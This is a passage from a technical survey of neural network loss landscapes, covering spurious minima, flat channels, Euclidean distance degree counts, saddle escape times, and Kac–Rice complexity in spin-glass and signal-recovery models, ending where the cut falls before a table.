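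The minimum at zero exists at every width because the XOR answer has no correlation with either input. Small hidden weights therefore don't improve the fit to second order, and any penalty makes the loss curve upward. In a network with one hidden neuron, the nearest transition state was only about 10⁻¹¹ higher than this minimum, so a slightly less precise search could have missed it or mistaken the two points for one.

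Two hidden neurons are enough to solve XOR, but in a wider network, weights that use only two neurons form a saddle point. With six hidden neurons, this saddle has index 4, with one descent direction for each unused neuron. At some penalty strengths, weights that use exactly three neurons form a minimum.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether XOR networks have bad minima, and *Visualising Basins of Attraction for the Cross-Entropy and the Squared Error* (2019) calls their conclusions somewhat contradictory. They disagree partly because they studied different problems. Mehta and colleagues warn that earlier studies often constructed their losses differently, so the landscapes may not be comparable.

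### Minima that are not there

A run can also seem to reach a minimum where none exists. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) reports long, nearly flat channels in which the loss keeps falling very slowly while some weights grow without limit.

They first studied the lines of critical points that come from copying a neuron. These lines can contain a stretch of local minima. In networks with two inputs, one to five hidden neurons and no biases, between 10% and 30% of the runs ended with duplicated neurons, the sign of such a stretch. When the neurons had biases, this almost never happened.

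The channels run parallel to these lines, but not necessarily close to them. In a channel, two neurons have nearly equal input weights, w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where Δ is a vector of length 1. Their output weights are c/2 + a/(2ε) and c/2 − a/(2ε), which become very large, with opposite signs, as ε shrinks. For an activation function σ, the pair of neurons then computes approximately

cσ(w·x) + a(Δ·x)σ′(w·x).

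The second term contains the derivative σ′ because the difference between the values of σ at two nearby inputs, divided by the distance between those inputs, approximates a derivative. Two neurons with finite weights usually cannot produce this function exactly. Two cubing neurons approach the target x₁²x₂ by the same process, without ever reaching it.

The approximation error is proportional to ε², and so is the loss that descent can still remove by moving further along the channel. Since the output weights are proportional to 1/ε, the slope along the channel is proportional to ε³. If the output weights grow tenfold, the slope becomes a thousand times smaller and the largest curvature across the channel becomes a hundred times larger. Gradient descent with step size α becomes unstable when the largest curvature exceeds 2/α, so it soon gets stuck at what looks like a flat minimum with finite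 weights.

To measure how common channels are, Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 networks from random starting weights, following gradient descent in the limit of small steps. Most of the networks had one hidden layer, with 2 to 16 neurons. They counted a run as entering a channel if the weights had become very large, two neurons had almost parallel input weights, and more than 90% of each late update was in the directions of the channel.

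Channels appeared for every data set, and more often when the target function was rougher. Losses in channels were similar to those at ordinary minima, so training that ends in a channel has not necessarily failed. In an example with two neurons, the best possible function lies at the end of a channel, and the loss has no global minimum at finite weights. The evidence that channels continue forever is mostly numerical. Martinelli and colleagues repeatedly halved ε and let the other weights readjust, and the loss kept falling. They expect channels in large models too, but have not yet measured how common channels are there.

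A penalty on large weights eventually outweighs the small gain from moving further along a channel, so the weights settle at a finite point. A search of the penalized loss may therefore find a real minimum where the original loss has none.

### How often ReLU networks end at bad minima

A small gradient and a Hessian with no negative eigenvalues therefore don't prove that a run has found a minimum. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, used a stricter test. They trained "student" networks to imitate "teacher" networks that had k ReLU neurons with perpendicular input weight vectors of length 1. Every output weight was fixed at 1, which rules out channels with diverging output weights. The inputs followed a standard Gaussian distribution, and the loss was half the squared error averaged over that whole distribution rather than over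 a finite sample.

Suppose that a run ends at a point where the loss is F, the gradient has length at most ε, every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least λ > 0, and the third derivatives in every direction are at most B in size nearby. At a distance t from this point, the loss is at least

F − εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6.

If ε is small enough, this is greater than F for some small t. The loss is then higher everywhere on a sphere around the point than at the point itself, so there must be a local minimum inside the sphere. Safran and Shamir checked these conditions with arithmetic of guaranteed precision. The minima were always within 2 × 10⁻⁶ of the points where the runs had ended, and their losses were too high for them to be global minima.

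For each pair of network sizes up to 20 neurons, they ran gradient descent 1,000 times. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a verified bad minimum:

| Teacher neurons | Student of equal width | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | none |
| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% | none |

With 20 neurons in both the teacher and student networks, 94% of runs ended at a bad minimum. Adding one extra student neuron made bad minima much rarer, but less so for large teachers. With 19 teacher neurons and 20 student neurons, 49.1% of runs still ended at a bad minimum. No run with two or more extra neurons ended at one, although larger networks might behave differently.

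*Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) explains part of this pattern by proving that adding a few neurons can turn families of symmetric bad minima into saddles. For one family, a single extra neuron is enough.

These minima are bad in the sense that descent missed a perfect fit, but they still fit fairly well. With 20 neurons in each network, the average loss at a bad minimum was 0.033. Always guessing the teacher's average output would give a loss of about 3.4, roughly a hundred times as much.

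The table shows how often runs ended at each kind of minimum, which can be very different from how many minima of each kind exist. With six neurons in each network, three of the 1,000 runs ended at a bad minimum, and it was the same one each time except for the order of the neurons. Five of its neurons nearly match five of the teacher's, and the sixth points in roughly the opposite direction to the teacher's remaining neuron. If the teacher's weight vectors lie along the coordinate axes, reordering the student's neurons or the inputs does not change the loss. These reorderings turn the one bad minimum into 4,320, while there are 720 global minima, one for each order of the neurons. Bad minima therefore outnumber global minima by at least six to one, yet only 0.3% of the runs ended at one.

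Safran and Shamir could estimate from their 1,000 runs how often descent reaches this kind of minimum, and at what loss. The number 4,320 comes from the symmetries of the problem. It is only a lower bound on the total number of bad minima, since there may be other kinds that none of the runs reached.

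## Does a higher count mean harder training?

Shahverdi and colleagues justify counting the critical points of a distance by saying that these points are closely related to the learning process. Marchetti and colleagues explain this relation by noting that critical points are the points where gradient descent can stop. But we can't tell from a list of these points how long gradient descent takes to reach a good one.

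Training can be harder in three senses: an exact solver may have more critical points to find, every possible algorithm may take longer to compute the best function, at least in the worst case, or gradient descent may need more steps to reach a good solution. The ED degree directly measures only the first.

### The cost of exact answers

Draisma and colleagues describe the ED degree as a measure of the algebraic complexity of writing down the nearest point. Training requires only a decimal approximation of that point, which can be much simpler than the exact form. In the weighted 3 × 3 problem with seven local minima, for example, one entry of a global minimum is about 0.0826. Ottaviani and colleagues give the exact entry as a root of a polynomial of degree 10 whose coefficients have up to 26 digits.

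Ottaviani and colleagues timed exact computations for a related problem, finding the nearest 3 × 4 matrix of rank at most 2 that also satisfies some extra linear equations. They used the ordinary distance and computed a Gröbner basis, a rewritten form of the critical equations that encodes all the solutions:

| Extra equations | ED degree | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 15 | 7.4 |
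| 2 | 43 | 132 |
| 3 | 71 | 1,120 |
| 4 | 83 | 2,696 |
| 6 | 83 | 5,764 |
| 8 | 49 | 1,619 |
| 10 | 6 | 6.4 |

The time rises and falls with the ED degree, although two problems with the same ED degree can differ in time by a factor of two. Most of the time goes into handling the very long numbers that exact arithmetic produces. With arithmetic modulo 65,521, which keeps the numbers short, every case in the table took less than three seconds. The time also rises with the ED degree when the weights change. For 4 × 4 matrices of rank at most 3, the fastest method took 0.2 seconds with equal weights, where the ED degree is 4, and 891 seconds with generic weights, where it is 284. These timings support the view of Maxim and colleagues that the ED degree is a good guide to how long exact methods take.

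### Verifying a trained network

An exact search is worth the computation for at least one task. A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. A user may want a guarantee that no change smaller than some ε to an input can alter the output. The guarantee requires the distance from the input to the decision boundary, where the two highest scores are equal. A local search could miss the nearest point of the boundary and give a false guarantee. A solver that finds every critical point of the distance avoids this error.

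Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, use the ED degree of the decision boundary to measure the cost of this search. The boundary is a variety in the space of inputs, and the weights stay fixed. For a network with one hidden layer that raises its weighted sums to the power d, the ED degree with generic weights is

d · (1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + … + (d − 1)^(m−1)),

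where m is the number of inputs or the number of hidden neurons, whichever is smaller. This equals 2m for squaring neurons and 3(2^m − 1) for cubing neurons. If there are s hidden layers, all at least as wide as the input, then m is the number of inputs and d^s replaces d in the formula. Narrower layers lower the count. With three inputs and two layers of squaring neurons, the ED degree is 52 if both layers have three neurons, 36 if the second has two, and 12 if the second has one.

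Attention layers also have fewer critical points than their degree suggests. A general cubic boundary in eight input variables has ED degree 765. Alexandr and colleagues found values from 7 to 479 for the cubic boundaries of lightning attention layers of various shapes.

They tested their solver, which uses homotopy continuation, on networks with eight inputs and two classes. The formula gives the ED degrees in this table:

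| Hidden neurons | Activation | ED degree | Average seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | square | 12 | 0.045–0.055 |
| 10 | square | 16 | 0.033–0.034 |
| 6 | cube | 189 | 5.4–5.8 |
| 10 | cube | 765 | 4.5–4.6 |

For 80 of the inputs, the networks had been trained to change their decision at a chosen point within distance ε. The solver correctly certified none of the 80. The search took about a hundred times longer with cubing neurons than with squaring neurons. But the wider cubing network was slightly faster to verify than the narrower one, although its ED degree is four times as high. This is probably because the solver follows the same number of paths for both networks, and more of them go to infinity for the narrower one.

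Most of the critical points that the solver finds have non-real coordinates, so they cannot be the nearest point. For an infinitely wide random network with one input, Alexandr and colleagues calculate that an average of d/√(2d − 1) of the d critical points are real, which is about 5 when d = 50.

The count for verification is unrelated to the count for training. For example, a wide enough squaring network with eight inputs and biases can express every quadratic function, so its function space is a linear space with ED degree 1, but its decision boundary has ED degree 16.

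### Exponentially many critical points and a fast algorithm

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve thousands of problems for which most experts believe no such algorithm exists.

A problem with a large ED degree can still be tractable. Finding the nearest matrix of rank at most 50 to a generic 100 × 100 matrix has about 10²⁹ critical points. The singular value decomposition solves it in roughly ten million arithmetic operations, because it gives the best 50 terms without examining the other combinations. The problem also suits gradient descent, because only one of these critical points is a local minimum.

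Lai, Lim and Ye (2025) give more examples in *Euclidean distance degree in manifold optimization*. The orthogonal n × n matrices have ED degree 2ⁿ, which is more than 10³⁰ for n = 100. For a generic real target, all 2ⁿ critical points are real. Each one replaces every singular value of the target with 1 or −1, and the nearest orthogonal matrix uses 1 throughout. Lai and colleagues had already proved that many other optimization problems on such sets are NP-hard, and they suggest that large ED degrees may reflect this. But they write that there is "as yet no definitive link" between the ED degree and tractability.

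### Weighted approximation

Low-rank approximation becomes much harder if each entry of the matrix can have its own weight in the loss. Gillis and Glineur (2010), in *Low-Rank Matrix Approximation with Weights or Missing Data is NP-hard*, proved that the weighted problem is NP-hard even when the rank is 1 and all the weights are positive.

The proof starts from the hard problem of finding the largest block of ones in a table of zeros and ones. A block is a choice of some rows and some columns such that every entry where they cross is 1. The proof turns this into an approximation problem by giving each 1 a weight of 1 and each 0 a large weight d. A good approximation must then be almost zero wherever the table is zero. A rank-one matrix can do this only by reproducing a single block of ones, and its loss is close to the number of ones outside the block.

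For example, the table with rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1) has four blocks that cannot be extended: two with four ones each, the whole third row, and the whole third column. As d grows, the losses for these blocks approach 3, 3, 4 and 4. Gillis and Glineur plotted the loss for this table with a weight of 100 on the zeros and 1 or 2 on the ones, and observed four local minima, one near each block. In larger tables, finding the lowest minimum amounts to finding the largest block.

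The number of critical points and the difficulty of the problem seem to change together here. For 3 × 3 matrices of rank 1, the number rises from 3 with equal weights to 39 with generic weights. If each entry's weight is instead the product of a row weight and a column weight, rescaling the rows and columns turns the problem into one with equal weights, which has 3 critical points and can be solved with the singular value decomposition.

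But a higher count does not always mean harder training. Exponentially many critical points are not enough to cause the hardness, because the 100 × 100 problem has them even with equal weights, where it is not hard. A tiny change to equal weights can also raise the count to its generic value, yet a few steps of descent from the old solution still reach the new one if the target's singular values are well separated.

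The hardness proof relies on very unequal weights. For the small table above, the proof requires d to be about 120 million to guarantee that the lowest loss is within ½ of 3. NP-hardness also concerns the worst cases as matrices grow, whereas the ED degree is the same for almost all targets, including easy ones.

### One critical point and a million steps

Gradient descent can be very slow even on a problem with a single critical point, such as fitting a linear function by least squares. The function space is flat, so the ED degree is 1, and there are no saddles or bad minima. But descent is slow when the curvature of the loss differs greatly between directions.

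Let κ be the largest curvature divided by the smallest, known as the condition number. A step that is safe in the steepest direction is very short in the flattest one. With the best fixed step size, each step multiplies the error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) in the worst case. The number of steps needed to reduce the error a thousandfold is then:

| Condition number κ | Steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 35 |
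| 100 | 346 |
| 10,000 | 34,539 |
| 1,000,000 | about 3.5 million |

Ordinary data can have large condition numbers. If a linear neuron has two inputs with equal variance and a correlation of 0.98, κ is 99. If the correlation is 0.9998, κ is 9,999. The ED degree is 1 in both cases, because it counts the points where the gradient is zero, regardless of how steep the loss is elsewhere. The difficulty of training also depends on the algorithm. Newton's method uses the curvature and solves any of these problems in one step.

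### Saddles side by side and saddles in a row

Lee and colleagues proved in 2016 that gradient descent almost never converges to a strict saddle, but their theorem does not bound how long it takes to escape one. That time depends more on how the saddles are arranged than on how many there are.

Consider the loss

¼(x₁² − 1)² + ¼(x₂² − 1)² + … + ¼(x_n² − 1)².

Each coordinate of a critical point is −1, 0 or 1, so there are 3ⁿ critical points. The 2ⁿ minima are all global, and the other critical points are all saddles except for a maximum at the origin. Gradient descent moves each coordinate independently, so it leaves all the saddle directions at the same time. The slowest coordinate is the one that starts closest to zero. If the starting values of 100 coordinates are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the closest will typically be about 0.01 from zero. In the limit of small steps, this coordinate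 takes 6.6 units of time to reach 0.99. With 10,000 coordinates, the closest will be about 0.0001 from zero, which takes 11.2 units. The same increase in coordinates raises the number of critical points from about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to more than 10⁴⁷⁷¹.

Saddles that descent must pass one after another can slow it far more. Simon Du and colleagues showed in 2017 that gradient descent can take exponential time to escape saddles, even from a natural random start. To see how the delay can build up, suppose descent leaves the first saddle along x₁, the second along x₂, and so on, and that all these coordinates start at the same small size. While descent is near one saddle, the coordinate that leads away from it grows exponentially, and the coordinates needed to escape later saddles shrink at the same rate.

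If the first escape takes time T, x₂ shrinks for that long before descent reaches the second saddle. It then needs another T to recover its starting size and T more to grow large, so the second escape takes 2T. By then x₃ has been shrinking for 3T, so the third escape takes 4T. The escape time doubles at each saddle, so passing 20 saddles takes about a million times as long as passing the first.

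A little noise prevents this. If a small random disturbance restores each coordinate to its starting size whenever descent reaches a new saddle, every escape takes about T, so escaping 20 saddles takes about 20T. Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent with suitable random perturbations finds an approximate local minimum in polynomial time. The perturbations do not change the loss, so the number of saddles is the same with or without them.

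### A single neuron with a million minima

Bad local minima can trap gradient descent permanently, so their number might seem a better guide to difficulty than the number of saddles. Peter Auer, Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth showed in 1996 that the squared-error loss of even a single neuron can have exponentially many local minima.

It is easy to construct an example with a neuron that computes tanh(w·x) and has n weights. For each weight, include two training examples whose inputs are zero in every other coordinate. In the coordinate of that weight, one has the input 10 and the desired output −0.5, and the other has the input 1 and the desired output 0.9. The loss is then g(w₁) + … + g(w_n), where

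g(w) = (tanh(10w) + 0.5)² + (tanh(w) − 0.9)².

The function g has a minimum of 0.90 near w = −0.04 and another of 2.25 near w = 1.47. Between them it rises to 2.65 near w = 0.22. Each weight can be at either minimum, so the loss of a neuron with n weights has 2ⁿ local minima, only one of which is global. With 20 weights and 40 examples, there are 1,048,576 local minima.

The starting weights determine whether these minima affect training. If all the weights start at zero, every weight moves to −0.04, and descent reaches the global minimum in as many steps as it would with one weight. If the starting weights come from a standard normal distribution, each has a 59% chance of starting below 0.22. The chance that all 20 start below 0.22 is about 1 in 40,000, so descent almost always ends at a bad minimum.

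No bad minima exist if some weights v fit all the examples exactly. The slope of the loss at w, in the direction from v to w, is the sum over the examples of

2(tanh(w·x) − tanh(v·x)) · (1 − tanh²(w·x)) · (w·x − v·x).

Since tanh is increasing, the first and last factors have the same sign, so every term is positive unless w and v give the same output. The gradient can therefore be zero only if w also fits every example.

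Even so, training can be extremely slow where tanh is nearly flat. Suppose the neuron has one weight, w, and must learn to output 0.5 for the input 1. The loss has only one critical point, but descent takes about 900 units of time from w = −5 and about 20 million from w = −10. Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir proved in 2020 that gradient methods learn a single neuron under mild assumptions about the activation function and the inputs, and that some assumptions of this kind are necessary.

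Changing the loss can remove the bad minima without changing the neuron or the data. The gradient of squared error contains the factor 1 − tanh²(w·x), which becomes very small when the neuron saturates. Dropping this factor and the constant 2 leaves the sum of (tanh(w·x) − y)x, which is the gradient of a convex loss. For the data above, this loss has a single minimum, with every weight near −0.043. For a neuron with a logistic activation, cross-entropy removes the corresponding factor.

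### Evidence from training runs

No published study appears to correlate the ED degree with training time. The closest evidence is the experiment by Kohn and colleagues, which compared two convolutional networks that can express the same functions. The network with the higher count reached targets with two real roots less often. This result concerns how often training succeeded, not how long it took. That network also had an extra layer, which changes the path of gradient descent as well as the count.

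A fair test would vary the count while keeping the architecture, the starting weights and the condition number as similar as possible. Changing the input distribution can change the ED degree of a fixed network, but it usually changes the curvature of the loss too. Any difference in training time could then come from the curvature alone, as it does in least squares.

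## Do counts in random landscapes predict when gradient descent fails?

Testing whether counts predict training requires losses for which both the number of critical points and the outcome of gradient descent are known. Random losses with many variables are suitable because physicists and probabilists can calculate how many minima they have on average and, for some models, where descent ends.

### The Kac–Rice formula

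Let f be a random smooth function of one variable. Its critical points are the zeros of the slope f′, and the Kac–Rice formula gives their expected number on an interval:

E[number] = ∫ p_x(0) · E[ |f″(x)|, given f′(x) = 0 ] dx.

Here p_x(0) is the probability density of the slope at x, evaluated at zero. It measures how often the slope at x is close to zero. On its own, this density would give more weight to critical points with less curvature, because the slope stays between −ε and ε over a stretch of length about 2ε/|f″| around each critical point. Multiplying by |f″(x)| cancels the dependence on curvature, so each critical point counts once.

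For example, let

f(x) = a cos x + b sin x + c cos 2x + d sin 2x,

where a, b, c and d are independent standard normal variables. At every x, f′ has variance 1 + 4 = 5, f″ has variance 1 + 16 = 17, and the two are independent. The density p_x(0) is 1/√(10π) and the mean of |f″| is √(34/π). Multiplying them and integrating over one period gives 2√(17/5), or about 3.69 critical points. Almost every such function has four complex critical points per period, of which two or four are real, so about 84% of the functions must have four real ones.

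With many weights, the gradient replaces the slope and the determinant of the Hessian H replaces the second derivative:

E[number] = ∫ p_w(0) · E[ |det H(w)|, given ∇L(w) = 0 ] dw.

Restricting the expectation to minima, or to critical points with a certain loss, counts only those points. The determinant is the hard part to compute. *A Universal Lower Bound for the Complexity of Gaussian-Divisible Spin Glasses* (2026) explains why Gaussian losses on a sphere are the easiest case. If all directions are statistically alike, the gradient at a point is independent of the loss and the Hessian there, so conditioning on ∇L(w) = 0 doesn't change their distribution.

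The complexity of a random landscape is the growth rate

Σ = lim (1/N) log E[number], as the dimension N tends to infinity.

If Σ is positive, the expected number of such points grows like e^(ΣN). If Σ is negative, there are usually none. This Σ is the annealed complexity, and rare landscapes can dominate it. For example, if a landscape has e^N minima with probability e^(−N/2) and one otherwise, the average number grows like e^(N/2), although almost every landscape has only one. The quenched complexity avoids this problem by averaging the logarithm of the number, but it is much harder to calculate.

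### Minima and saddles at different heights

The best-understood random landscape is the spherical p-spin model, a spin glass whose loss is a random homogeneous polynomial of degree p,

L(σ) = N^(−(p−1)/2) · Σ J_{i₁…i_p} σ_{i₁} ⋯ σ_{i_p}.

The coefficients J are independent standard normal variables, and σ is a point on the sphere of radius √N. For p = 2, the critical points are the eigenvectors of a random matrix, so there are only 2N. For p ≥ 3, Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010), in *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses*, proved that the complexity of all critical points is ½ log(p − 1) and that the complexity of minima is lower by (p − 2)/p. For p = 3 and N = 1,000, the exponential factor, e raised to N times the complexity, is about 10¹⁵⁰ for all critical points and 600,000 for minima.

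They also found that critical points form layers according to their index. For p = 3, the layers are:

| Loss divided by N | Critical points, with overwhelming probability |
|---|---|
| below −1.657 | none |
| −1.657 to −1.653 | minima only |
| −1.653 to −1.650 | minima and saddles of index 1 |
| −1.650 to −1.633 | minima and saddles of low index |
| above −1.633 | only points whose index grows with N |

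The last boundary, the threshold, is −2√((p − 1)/p) for general p. Even the highest minima are only about 1.5% above the global minimum.

The layers come from the Hessian, which at a critical point is a random matrix plus a multiple of the identity that grows as the loss falls. The eigenvalues of the random matrix fill a fixed interval. The added term shifts this interval, and at the threshold its lower end is zero. Above the threshold, a fixed fraction of the eigenvalues is negative. A minimum there would need all of them to be positive, and the probability of this falls like e^(−cN²) for some positive c.

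These counts are averages, which can differ from typical counts. *Geometry of spherical spin glasses* (2026) describes how the Kac–Rice formula also gives the average square of the number of critical points, by counting pairs of them. Such calculations have shown that in some models, including this one at low losses, the average count grows at the same exponential rate as the typical count (the annealed and quenched complexities agree).

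### Networks as spin glasses

Choromanska and colleagues derived the p-spin model from a ReLU network with one output. The output is a sum over all paths through the network, in which each active path contributes an input multiplied by the weights along the path. With H layers of weights, each product has H weights, as in a p-spin model with p = H. To make the match exact, they assumed that:

- every path has its own independent Gaussian input;
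- each path is active with the same probability, independently of the inputs;
- the network has only Λ different weights, where Λ^H is the number of paths, and every product of H of them occurs equally often;
- the sum of the squared weights is fixed.

These are large changes. A network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 neurons and one output has 210 weights and 1,000 paths. The model replaces those weights with 10 and the 10 inputs with 1,000 independent ones. The loss also no longer depends on the labels, so there is nothing to learn.

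The evidence that real networks behave similarly is qualitative. Choromanska and colleagues ran stochastic gradient descent on spin glasses of dimension 25 to 500, from 1,000 starts per size. The final losses gathered around the threshold as the dimension grew. They then trained 1,000 networks at each of several sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden neurons, on shrunken MNIST digits. After rescaling, the spread of the final test losses also narrowed as the networks grew. But the experiment did not count critical points, and final losses could become more alike in large networks for many reasons.

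The p-spin model seems to match trained networks poorly in at least one respect. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the Hessians of trained networks consistently have a few very large eigenvalues and a broad mass near zero. The p-spin model has no such separate large eigenvalues. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020) extended the derivation beyond ReLU units in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, but they describe the original assumptions as "very strong". Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015) had themselves presented the landscape of multilayer networks to other theorists as an unsolved problem in *Open Problem*.

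Becker, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *Geometry of energy landscapes and the optimizability of deep neural networks*, used the same model to argue that depth makes networks easier to train. They give the number of critical points as

((H − 1)^Λ − 1)/(H − 2).

If the total number of weights is fixed, a deeper network has narrower layers and a smaller Λ. With equal widths and about 400 weights, the formula gives:

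| Layers of weights, H | Width, Λ | Critical points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.9 | 15,000 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 290,000 |
| 7 | 8.1 | 390,000 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 250,000 |
| 20 | 4.6 | 38,000 |

The count falls only after rising 25-fold, and by then the layers have few neurons. It is also a count of complex solutions, derived from a version of Bézout's theorem. For H = 3 and Λ = 2 it is 3, the number of critical functions of the cubing neuron with equally spaced inputs. In the p-spin model, the complex count grows like (p − 1)^N, but the average real count grows only like (p − 1)^(N/2), roughly its square root.

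Becker and colleagues compared minima of networks with two and six hidden layers on ten standard data sets, and found that the minima of the deeper networks were closer together. This agrees with another prediction of their model, but it does not test the model's count of critical points, because they did not count critical points in real networks.

### Losses that depend on data

A training loss is a sum over examples and is generally not a Gaussian random function of the weights. Maillard, Ben Arous and Biroli (2019), in *Landscape Complexity for the Empirical Risk of Generalized Linear Models*, extended the Kac–Rice method to a single neuron trained to match another neuron's outputs on m random inputs with n coordinates each. They let m and n tend to infinity with the ratio α = m/n fixed and greater than 1.

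The loss depends on the neuron's weights only through its weighted sums on the m inputs, so the calculation groups weight vectors by the histogram of these sums. For each histogram, the Kac–Rice formula has a term for the density of the gradient at zero and one for the determinant. A third term penalizes histograms far from a normal distribution, which are exponentially rare. The annealed complexity is the largest total over all histograms. The paper also derives a formula for the quenched complexity with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from physics. It leaves open which activation functions and ratios α give a positive complexity, and how that relates to gradient descent.

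*Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension* (Asgari, Montanari and Saeed, 2025) extends the rigorous part to models with several neurons and removes some technical assumptions. *Landscape Complexity for the Empirical Risk of Generalized Linear Models* (Tsironis and Moustakas, 2025) allows correlations between the input coordinates, as in structured data.

### A signal hidden in noise

The clearest comparison between critical-point counts and gradient descent comes from the spiked matrix-tensor model, which contains a signal to learn. The signal is an unknown vector x* with N coordinates, and the task is to recover it from noisy measurements of all the products x*ᵢx*ⱼ and x*ᵢx*ⱼx*ₖ. The noise has variance Δ₂ for pairs and Δ₃ for triples. The loss is the squared error, with each type of measurement weighted by the inverse of its noise variance. The pairs alone would give a simple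 landscape, but the triples make it rough.

Sarao Mannelli, Krzakala and colleagues (2019), in *Passed & Spurious*, calculated the signal strength 1/Δ₂ at which the bad minima disappear, meaning the minima that are poorly correlated with the signal. They compared it with the strength at which two algorithms start to succeed. One is gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of small steps. The other is approximate message passing, an iterative method designed for problems of this kind. The table gives the strength needed in each case, using the exact formula for gradient flow that followed later the same year:

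| Noise Δ₃ | Message passing succeeds | Gradient flow succeeds | Bad minima disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 | 2.00 | 2.57 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.37 | 1.57 |

For Δ₃ = 1 and a signal strength between 2 and 2.57, gradient flow finds the signal despite exponentially many bad minima. Predicting success only once the minima disappear would wrongly imply failure throughout this range. Message passing succeeds with an even weaker signal on the same loss, so no count that depends only on the loss could give the right threshold for both algorithms.

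Descent can also be slow when there are no bad minima. For Δ₃ = 4, gradient flow slowed considerably while the signal strength was still above 1.57, where no bad minima exist. The time it took was numerically estimated to diverge only at a lower signal strength, near 1.35.

### How descent avoids the remaining minima

Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?*, explained the gap by looking at the Hessian. A random starting point has almost no correlation with the signal, so the critical points that matter at first are uncorrelated with it too. At these points the Hessian is, up to a positive factor,

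W + tI − θeeᵀ.

The eigenvalues of the random matrix W fill the interval from −2 to 2. The shift t increases as the loss falls, as in the p-spin model. The vector e points towards the signal, and θ = s/√(2/Δ₃ + s), where s = 1/Δ₂ is the signal strength.

Without the last term, critical points are minima when t is above 2. The highest minima, at t = 2, are the most numerous and have nearly flat directions, so Sarao Mannelli and colleagues expected them to have the largest basins of attraction and to trap the flow. The last term has no effect on the lowest eigenvalue as long as θ is at most 1. When θ exceeds 1, one eigenvalue separates from the rest and moves to

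t − θ − 1/θ.

At t = 2, this is negative for every θ above 1, so the trapping minima become saddles with a descent direction towards the signal as soon as θ passes 1. For Δ₃ = 1, this happens when s = √(2 + s), which gives s = 2, the strength at which gradient flow starts to succeed.

Lower minima have a larger t, so they stay stable for longer. At s = 2.1, θ + 1/θ is about 2.0013. Typical critical points with t between 2 and 2.0013 have become saddles, but exponentially many minima remain with t between 2.0013 and about 2.005. Gradient flow descends from above, so it reaches the new saddles and leaves towards the signal before it gets to those minima.

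The calculated path of the flow agrees with this account. At strengths of 1.5 and 1.9, the loss levels off at the threshold and stays there. At 2.3 and 2.7, it levels off near the threshold, then falls to the global minimum. A separate calculation from the equations of motion gives the same formula for the critical strength. Both derivations use physicists' methods, so the formula is still a mathematical conjecture.

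Here the Kac–Rice approach predicts when gradient descent fails through the stability of one class of critical points. The number of minima changes little at s = 2, even though the behavior of the flow changes there.

### Phase retrieval

The same mechanism appears in phase retrieval, which means recovering a vector from the absolute values of weighted sums of its coordinates. Let α be the number of measurements per coordinate. *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (2020) reports that gradient descent failed to reach zero loss at α = 6 but reached it quickly at α = 18 and α = 24. In a run with 2,048 coordinates and α = 10, the loss crossed the predicted threshold after about 1,210 steps. One eigenvalue of the Hessian separated from the others at that point, and descent then moved towards the solution.

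*Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* compares the Kac–Rice predictions with runs in 512 dimensions. The count helped predict how failed runs end. Their final losses were close to the loss at which minima are most numerous, and their Hessian eigenvalues had almost exactly the predicted distribution. But for starts uncorrelated with the signal, the boundary between failure and success was again close to where typical minima become unstable, even though the calculated bound still allowed exponentially many minima there.

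In finite dimensions, descent can succeed at even smaller α. *The Role of the Time-Dependent Hessian in High-Dimensional Optimization* (2024) shows that for α above 1.13, the Hessian at a random starting point already has a downward direction towards the signal. In infinite dimension, the flow does not benefit from this direction and still ends at the threshold when α is too small. With finitely many coordinates, the random start has a small correlation with the signal, and the early curvature can amplify it before the flow gets stuck. Calculations for infinite dimension can therefore overestimate the α needed in runs of practical size.

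### Pure and mixed models

In a p-spin model without a signal, failure means stopping above the global minimum. Leticia Cugliandolo and Jorge Kurchan predicted in 1993 that descent from a random start ends exactly at the threshold energy, where critical points change from minima to saddles. *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics* (Sellke, 2023) proved this for gradient descent with a little noise, over times that do not grow with N. The landscape calculation therefore gives the correct stopping energy in this case.

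The agreement depends on a special property of these pure models, in which all terms have the same degree. In them, the loss at a critical point determines the shift of the Hessian, so all marginal minima, those on the verge of instability, have the same loss. In mixed models, which combine terms of different degrees, the shift depends on how much each degree contributes to the loss. *On weak ergodicity breaking in mean-field spin glasses* (Folena and Zamponi, 2023) points out that marginal minima in these models occur over a broad range of losses.

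*Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape* (Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2019) first showed that gradient descent in mixed models need not end at the threshold, and that its final loss depends on where it starts. Even for random starts, Folena and Zamponi found a gap between the final loss and the threshold, which widened quickly as the difference between the two degrees grew.

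Lang, Citro and colleagues (2026), in *Aging Phase Diagram and Exact Asymptotic Energies of Mixed Spherical Spin Glasses*, derived formulas for the loss that gradient flow reaches from a random start. They compare it with the algorithmic bound, the lowest loss that known polynomial-time algorithms can reach. The formulas give the following values, divided by N, where the percentages are shares of the variance of the loss:

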